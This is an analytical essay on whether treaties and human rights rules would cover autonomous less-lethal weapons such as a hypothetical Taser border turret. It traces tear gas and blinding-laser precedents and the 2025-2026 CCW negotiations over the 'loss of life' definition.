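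Official attitudes to tear gas have also changed since Vietnam. Rusk openly defended its use there, while Russia denies using it in Ukraine, and dozens of governments have condemned the attacks. A rule still has some force if countries feel they have to deny breaking it. But denial doesn't protect the soldiers in the dugout, and RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* argues that the rule is under severe strain.

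The exemption probably made Russia's violations easier and its denials more plausible, but Russia's motive came from the war. This is a weaker effect than the one critics claim, which is that accepting a less-lethal weapon in policing makes people accept it elsewhere. Rusk's 1965 argument fits the critics' claim better, and the convention was partly a response to that argument.

### The ban on blinding lasers

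By the early 1990s, several countries were developing lasers that could damage soldiers' eyes from far away, and in 1995 a Chinese state company was offering one, the ZM-87, for export. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross campaigned for a ban, arguing that deliberately blinding people was needlessly cruel and that a portable, silent weapon would spread quickly.

In October 1995, countries adopted a protocol on blinding lasers under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively cruel or indiscriminate. The protocol, which took effect in 1998, bans using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if that is only one of their functions. It doesn't ban developing or keeping them.

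The protocol left most military lasers legal, including those that measure distance, guide bombs or disable cameras. Armies must take precautions against blinding people with these lasers, but accidental blinding during legitimate use isn't a violation. The protocol also doesn't forbid lasers powerful enough to kill.

Dazzlers, which temporarily overwhelm a person's vision, are the legal weapons most similar to the banned blinding lasers. LeVine and Rutigliano explain why American troops wanted them in Iraq. In March 2003, soldiers at a checkpoint near Najaf fired on a van that ignored shouted warnings, killing seven women and children. Checkpoint casualties later fell as troops began using dazzlers and vehicle-stopping devices. LeVine worked for the Pentagon's non-lethal weapons office, and other changes at checkpoints could have contributed to the decline, but a visible warning before gunfire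 plausibly saved lives.

American troops also used dazzlers in Afghanistan to deter people throwing rocks at vehicles. This use would often have added force rather than replaced gunfire. But no army is known to have gone from dazzlers to widespread use of lasers built to blind, so allowing dazzlers has not visibly weakened the ban on blinding lasers.

This is good evidence that such a line can hold, but this one had several advantages. Armies had few blinding lasers to give up and could keep every laser they relied on, and the United States had renounced blinding lasers a month before the protocol was adopted. Tear gas was much harder to restrict, because police already used it everywhere and soldiers had found it useful in Vietnam.

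### What carries over to software

The OPCW's laboratories could find CS in a grenade weeks after it landed. If the drone in the February 2025 incident had carried software that could release grenades by itself, its burned remains might not have shown whether a person or the software was in control. An investigator would need the operator's records, which the accused side would probably hold and could alter.

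The Chemical Weapons Convention's test of types and quantities doesn't work well for software either. A country with far more tear gas than its police could use would arouse suspicion if others learned the amount. But one copy of a program can equip any number of drones. An exemption that let police drones fire automatically could therefore give an army usable software with no factory or stockpile to reveal it. The army would still have to adapt it, since software that recognizes a suspect in a hallway may be poor at finding a soldier in a trench.

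The laser protocol's wording is more useful because it covers weapons even if permanent blinding is only one of their functions. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the ban by adding a harmless setting. A rule on autonomy could similarly cover any machine able to fire by itself, even if its owner promises to keep a person in control. Such a rule would cover South Korea's Super aEgis 2 turret even when a soldier controls the gun. But a software update could later add automatic firing to a machine that had passed inspection.

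The laser protocol has held without inspectors, probably because few armies badly wanted the weapon. Many armies do want autonomous weapons, partly because an enemy can jam the radio link to a human operator. A ban on their use in war would therefore have to work without the low demand or the physical traces of use that helped the earlier treaties. Demand from police still seems low, judging by how little resistance North Dakota's ban on automatic firing met.

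## Whether a treaty on autonomous weapons would cover less-lethal ones

A turret on a border fence could detect anyone climbing over, shout a warning, and fire a Taser at people who keep climbing, without a guard making any decision. No such turret appears to exist, but its capabilities do. The turret in Hebron tracks people and fires less-lethal rounds, and South Korea's Super aEgis 2 can fire without a human operator.

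A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the fence turret, for two reasons. The countries meeting in Geneva are discussing *lethal* autonomous weapon systems, and a Taser isn't meant to kill. They are also discussing rules for armed conflict, and most border fences are not in conflict zones.

The talks take place under the CCW, the convention that includes the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, drafted "elements of an instrument", passages that could go into a future agreement but are not yet binding.

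### How "loss of life" entered the definition

The expert group's draft of December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), probably covered the fence turret. It defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that could identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The definition did not mention death, and a note below it added that a system still counted if it could be used without killing, for instance "to damage or destroy objects or to cause injury".

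The note most naturally describes a deadly weapon used without killing anyone, such as an autonomous gun that shoots out a truck's tires. A machine that can only injure people is slightly different, but the main sentence didn't require a weapon to be able to kill, so the only argument for leaving out a Taser turret was the word "lethal" in the name. The June 2026 draft, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), had much the same main sentence.

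On August 31, at the start of the group's final week, South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force" or "causing death to a person" to the main sentence, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Its delegate said "lethal" was part of the group's mandate and should keep its plain meaning. Australia was open to the change. It understood the new words to mean that a system must be capable of lethal force, but would still count when someone used it in a non-lethal way.

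India had proposed a different limit, covering only systems "designed to" do these things instead of all systems that can. Combined with a reference to lethal force, that wording would have excluded nearly every less-lethal machine, since their makers don't design them to kill.

Panama objected that the term "lethal" has no basis in international humanitarian law, which protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects their property. Mexico said the word would exclude a range of systems. Ireland thought adding it would upset a compromise that had taken years to reach. New Zealand worried that it could make the definition too narrow, and wanted any text that included it to state that "lethal" refers to what the weapon can do.

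Campaigners generally make the same point as Panama. Stop Killer Robots' *Box I* (2025), a statement to the same group, refers to an instrument on "autonomous weapons systems" and leaves out "lethal". Whether a weapon kills also depends on where it hits and how soon the victim gets medical care. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons covered both lethal and non-lethal force, so a military can evidently write rules without relying on the distinction between them.

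In den Bosch added a mention of lethal force to the main sentence anyway, explaining that some delegations, which he did not name, would not accept the paragraph without it.

The group adopted its report on September 4. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the final definition, which now requires that a system be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". According to a United Nations transcript, before the group adopted the text by consensus, in den Bosch stated his interpretation that the definition depends on what a system can do, including how it engages a target, and not on its purpose or main function. A system that can kill still counts when someone uses it without killing. The group had considered tests based on purpose but had not adopted them.

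### Is a Taser capable of killing?

Some less-lethal machines clearly fall within the September definition. The makers of South Korea's older sentry gun, the SGR-A1, offered it with a machine gun or rubber bullets. If such a gun could fire by itself and had both weapons fitted, it would meet the definition even when it fired only rubber bullets.

The fence turret is a harder case. At roughly one death per 2,000 shocks, if such turrets shocked 10,000 people, about five would die, and examiners would probably link one of those deaths to the Taser. The turret is therefore capable of killing in the literal sense.

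But read literally, the new words would exclude hardly anything, because almost any weapon aimed at people eventually kills someone. The countries that insisted on those words presumably thought they would make a difference. Lawyers usually avoid readings that leave a phrase with no effect, so a country that wanted to exclude Tasers would have a decent argument, much stronger than the one it had under the December text.

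To bring the turret under the rules, critics would have to stress how deadly Tasers are, while a manufacturer would have to stress how safe they are. The safety argument is harder to make for this turret, because Axon accepts that falls after a shock have killed people, and everyone the turret shocks would be partway up a fence.

The choice of ammunition could decide whether a treaty covers a less-lethal turret. One common Taser cartridge reaches 25 feet, so a turret could cover at most 50 feet of fence, and a mile would need more than 100 turrets. A builder might prefer rubber bullets or other impact rounds, which reach farther. Those rounds have themselves killed people, so a turret firing them would more clearly be capable of killing than one firing Taser cartridges.

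#### When the weapon changes

An autonomous drone with a Taser might not meet the definition, but it certainly would if the Taser were replaced with a pistol, at least in war. This is reassuring for critics who worry that less-lethal machines will lead to lethal ones, because the rules would apply at the step they fear most.

A treaty's rules might not apply to any of the steps leading up to an autonomous gun. An army could spend years developing its software on Tasers, then cite that record to argue that the gun was reliable enough to meet the rules.

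Sari points out that it can also be unclear what counts as a system. Earlier drafts required a system's parts to be "functionally integrated", which suggested that each part was necessary for the weapon to work. The final text requires only that the parts operate together. In a network of cameras, software and weapons, the parts that act together can change from one shot to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which of them make up the system. A border fence with shared cameras, some Taser turrets and a few guns would raise this problem.

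#### When a guard picks the targets

A machine falls outside the definition if people have already chosen its specific target or group of targets. In den Bosch explained that the group must be one the personnel themselves have identified, such as a particular military formation. If they choose only a category and the machine determines who fits it, the machine is still covered by the definition.

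A guard who sets the turret to shock anyone crossing after dark has chosen a category of people, so the turret would count as autonomous, leaving aside the question of lethality. A guard who marks five people on a screen and tells the turret to shock them when they come within range has arguably chosen a specific group. The turret might then fall outside the rules, even though nobody decides on each shock.

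Ireland warned that an operator's judgment about a target becomes less reliable the longer a machine runs. For example, by the time the five people on the fence come within range, one may have turned back and another may be holding a child.

### Being covered is not the same as being banned

Even if the fence turret fell within the definition, the elements would not obviously prohibit it. The December draft prohibited systems that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot otherwise comply with humanitarian law. It required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for other systems. Countries were to provide this by limiting the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and by ensuring that someone could switch the system off in time.

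A turret bolted to a fence meets several of those conditions more easily than a drone does. It covers a small, fixed area, carries a known number of darts and can have an off switch. The limit on duration is the hardest to meet, because a border turret is useful only if it runs every night. The draft also included a provision that countries restrict these systems to military objects, which would have been a strong argument against aiming a turret at people, but that provision had been removed by August 2026.

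The December draft also told countries not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer systems that cannot be used lawfully. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch removed the corresponding paragraph in the last week. He said that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers. The deletion matters for less-lethal machines because sales are an obvious way for military technology to reach police.

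Türkiye accepted the elements on the understanding that they created no new legal duties and did not require constant, direct human control of a weapon. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report understated the progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. That seems fair. The elements are a useful draft, but a country could accept all of them and still build the fence turret.

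### The limit to armed conflict

Removing the word "lethal" would not extend the treaty to policing. The elements are based throughout on international humanitarian law, which the December draft describes as applying to armed conflict. The draft opens with a bracketed phrase limiting the definition to the scope of the CCW. When countries extended that convention to civil wars in 2001, they expressly excluded riots and other internal disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. Police use of an autonomous tear gas drone on protesters would therefore fall outside the convention, even if it injured many people.

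The Chemical Weapons Convention needed an exception for police because it applies in peace as well as war. An agreement on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would apply only in armed conflict, so it would leave out policing without anyone having to justify an exception.

The same turret could therefore face different rules on different borders:

- Between North and South Korea, which never signed a peace treaty, the CCW rules would apply if fighting resumed, and South Korea might accept that they apply already.
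- On the border between the United States and Mexico, there is no armed conflict, and human rights standards govern the border guards.
- In the occupied West Bank, humanitarian law applies, but so do law enforcement rules when soldiers act as police. Israel disputes that its human rights treaties apply there.

In the third case, less-lethal turrets already exist. An army that can choose between two sets of rules will be tempted to choose the more permissive one for each shot.

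A CCW agreement could still affect police indirectly. If it banned countries from developing or selling certain machines, companies would have fewer of them to offer police. A rule that covered only use would have much less effect. The elements adopted in September no longer include the paragraph on manufacturing, so they give this indirect protection little support.

### The rules that already apply to police

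Police and border guards already have to follow human rights standards. The 1990 UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials are not a treaty, but courts and UN bodies often rely on them. The Principles partly support Rick Smith's argument for better Tasers. Under them, governments should develop non-lethal weapons that reduce the need for deadly ones, but should also evaluate those weapons carefully and control their use to protect uninvolved people.

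The principles require that force be necessary and proportionate, and that officers try non-violent means first and get medical help for anyone they hurt. The drafters assumed that an officer would make these judgments. A turret could issue a warning and wait, which might count as trying milder means first, but it could not go to help someone it had injured.

The UN human rights office published more detailed guidance on less-lethal weapons in 2020. It describes firing a Taser's darts as a way to stop someone at a distance who poses an imminent threat of injury, and advises against repeated or prolonged shocks. A person climbing a fence usually poses no such threat, so shocking them would usually breach the standard, whether a guard or the turret did it and whether or not the turret was autonomous.

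Autonomy matters more in the unusual case where force might be justified, such as a climber with a gun. The turret would have to distinguish a gun from a phone, detect a surrender, and determine whether the person was a danger to anyone. In Taylor's experiment, trained officers given a misleading alert often failed to tell a gun from a phone.

#### What UN experts have said about machines

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings from 2010 to 2016, called for national moratoriums on lethal autonomous robots in his 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. *Autonomous Armed Drones and the Challenges to Consensus*, a book chapter that draws on Heyns's work, describes such machines as able to decide whom to "kill or harm", so even the concern about lethal robots included harm short of death.

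The following year, Heyns discussed less-lethal and unmanned weapons in policing in a report to the UN General Assembly. In their 2016 recommendations on policing protests, he and Maina Kiai, the special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, called on countries to prohibit autonomous weapons that need no meaningful human control and to use remotely controlled force only with the greatest caution. That recommendation did not depend on whether the weapon was lethal.

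The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, took a narrower position in 2020. It said that police must never use fully autonomous weapons at assemblies if the weapons can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention. A machine that sprays pepper gel on a crowd by itself could fall outside that prohibition. The word "lethal" therefore leaves a gap in human rights guidance as well as in the Geneva text, although the general rules on necessary and proportionate force would still apply to the spray.

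Heyns also argued that it offends human dignity for a machine to decide whether a person lives or dies. This objection is weaker for a Taser, because the person usually survives and can complain or sue. It still partly applies, because someone who asks why the turret shocked them may learn only that the software classified them as a climber.

*A Hazard to Human Rights*, which Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published in 2025, makes the broadest case for a treaty that covers law enforcement as well as war. It argues that autonomous weapons threaten the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and a remedy, as well as human dignity and freedom from discrimination. The right to a remedy is particularly relevant to the fence, because a migrant injured by the turret may be across an international border within minutes, with no officer to name in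 a complaint and no practical way to reach a court.

These standards would therefore apply to the fence turret, but they are mostly used to judge force after the fact, and several are guidance that governments can ignore. A treaty could prohibit the turret before anyone installs it.

### Four places to draw the line

#### No autonomous targeting of people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, regardless of the controls on them. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning the development and use of systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It would also ban systems whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase resembles the definition in the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, and the fence turret is much like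 a landmine that gives electric shocks.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons used against people would not risk attacking wounded or surrendering soldiers. For example, a soldier convulsing on the ground after an autonomous turret hits him with a Taser can't fight, but the turret may register the convulsions as movement and fire again.

The working paper also warns that these weapons could spread from armies to law enforcement, where they would probably violate human rights law. The history of armed drones fits this path better than the one critics usually worry about, in which police machines lead to military ones.

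The ICRC's principle would prohibit the fence turret, but its proposed wording might not. The wording applies to "LAWS", the abbreviation for *lethal* autonomous weapon systems, so it would reopen the argument about whether a Taser can kill. It would also be part of a CCW agreement, and that convention applies only to armed conflict. The ban on development is the part most likely to help outside war. On December 3, 2026, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) still called for a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

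#### No delegating the decision to kill

Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School, argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to give machines the authority to start using lethal force, and that a human must decide in each case whether the killing is legitimate. He applied this to peacetime as well as war, so it covers police too.

The principle does have a gap for Tasers. A government could say that the turret decides only whether to shock someone, and that any death is an accident. Asaro later went further in a 2016 article on police robots, *Hands Up, Don't Shoot!*, where he called on researchers to stop designing robots that use violent or lethal force against people. "Violent" plainly includes a Taser. The change shows that a principle written for war may need different wording for policing.

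#### Human control over any force

A third possible rule, suggested by Heyns and Kiai's recommendation, would require a person to control every use of force, lethal or not. If countries applied it in both peace and war, it would close both gaps, and a turret that decided by itself to shock a climber would be illegal anywhere.

One objection is that people already accept some automatic force. An electric fence shocks whoever touches it, and some American prisons have installed fences that can kill. A supporter of the turret might ask why a Taser mounted on a fence is worse than current running through it. One answer is that a person who sees the warning sign on an electric fence can avoid the shock, while the turret fires from a distance at someone it has classified as a target, and that person can't know what will set it off. The drafters would still have to explain this difference, or the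 treaty would also ban the electric fences used on farms.

Enforcement is the bigger weakness. A guard who presses "approve" every time the turret finds a climber satisfies a carelessly worded version of the rule. Under the December elements, countries were at least supposed to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily, but only "as much as possible".

#### Existing law only

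According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said at a September meeting to prepare for the review conference that humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each country to decide how humans should control its weapons.

The United States has taken a similar position but puts more emphasis on guidelines. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reported that the US government did not support a ban, and cited its 2018 argument that automated targeting could strike military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians. That argument hardly applies to a border fence, where there are usually no military targets and almost everyone is a civilian.

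Under existing law alone, most of the turret's shocks outside war would still be illegal because they would violate the rules on necessary force. But nothing would stop a government from buying the turret, and each victim would have to prove the violation afterward.

#### The fence turret under each line

The table assumes that each line applies at the border in question.

| Proposed line | Taser, turret decides | Taser, guard decides each shock | Gun, turret decides |
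|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomous targeting of people (ICRC) | Banned in principle, but the wording leaves doubt | Allowed | Banned |
| No delegating the decision to kill (Asaro, 2012) | Probably allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Human control over any force (Heyns and Kiai) | Banned | Allowed if the guard really decides | Banned |
| Existing law only (Russia, United States) | No ban, but most shocks unlawful outside war | Same | No ban, but most shots unlawful outside war |

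"Allowed" means only that the line does not prohibit the machine. A guard who shocked a harmless climber by remote control would still break the rules on police force.

The first three lines all ban the autonomous gun, so they differ most on the machines that less-lethal weapons make possible. A treaty based on Asaro's original principle would let a country automate the Taser first. The ICRC's principle and the human-control rule would both prevent that. The ICRC's is probably the easier of the two to enforce, because outsiders can often learn from sales brochures and manuals what a machine is supposed to target, but they have almost no way to tell how carefully a guard in the control room thinks.

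### The 2026 review conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from November 16 to 20, 2026, to decide what to do with the elements. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations on rules. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but under the consensus rule one country could still block negotiations.

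*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing reporting by Politico and NPR, recounts that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, so the other countries carried on informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

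Countries at UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law, which could be binding or optional. A group of experts will report back in 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling this a "significant achievement" while conceding that it might be seen less favorably. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The countries that had wanted firm rules gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

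After the decision, countries can still argue about "loss of life", because the definition in the elements is provisional and open to change. The limit to armed conflict will be harder to remove, since the 2028 instrument is supposed to come under humanitarian law. A country that wants an international ban on the fence turret in peacetime would probably do better to start outside the CCW. The UN General Assembly can address peacetime uses and decides by vote. Supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster bombs got their treaties by leaving the CCW and negotiating without the countries that objected. But those treaties don't bind the countries that stayed out, which include Russia and the United States.
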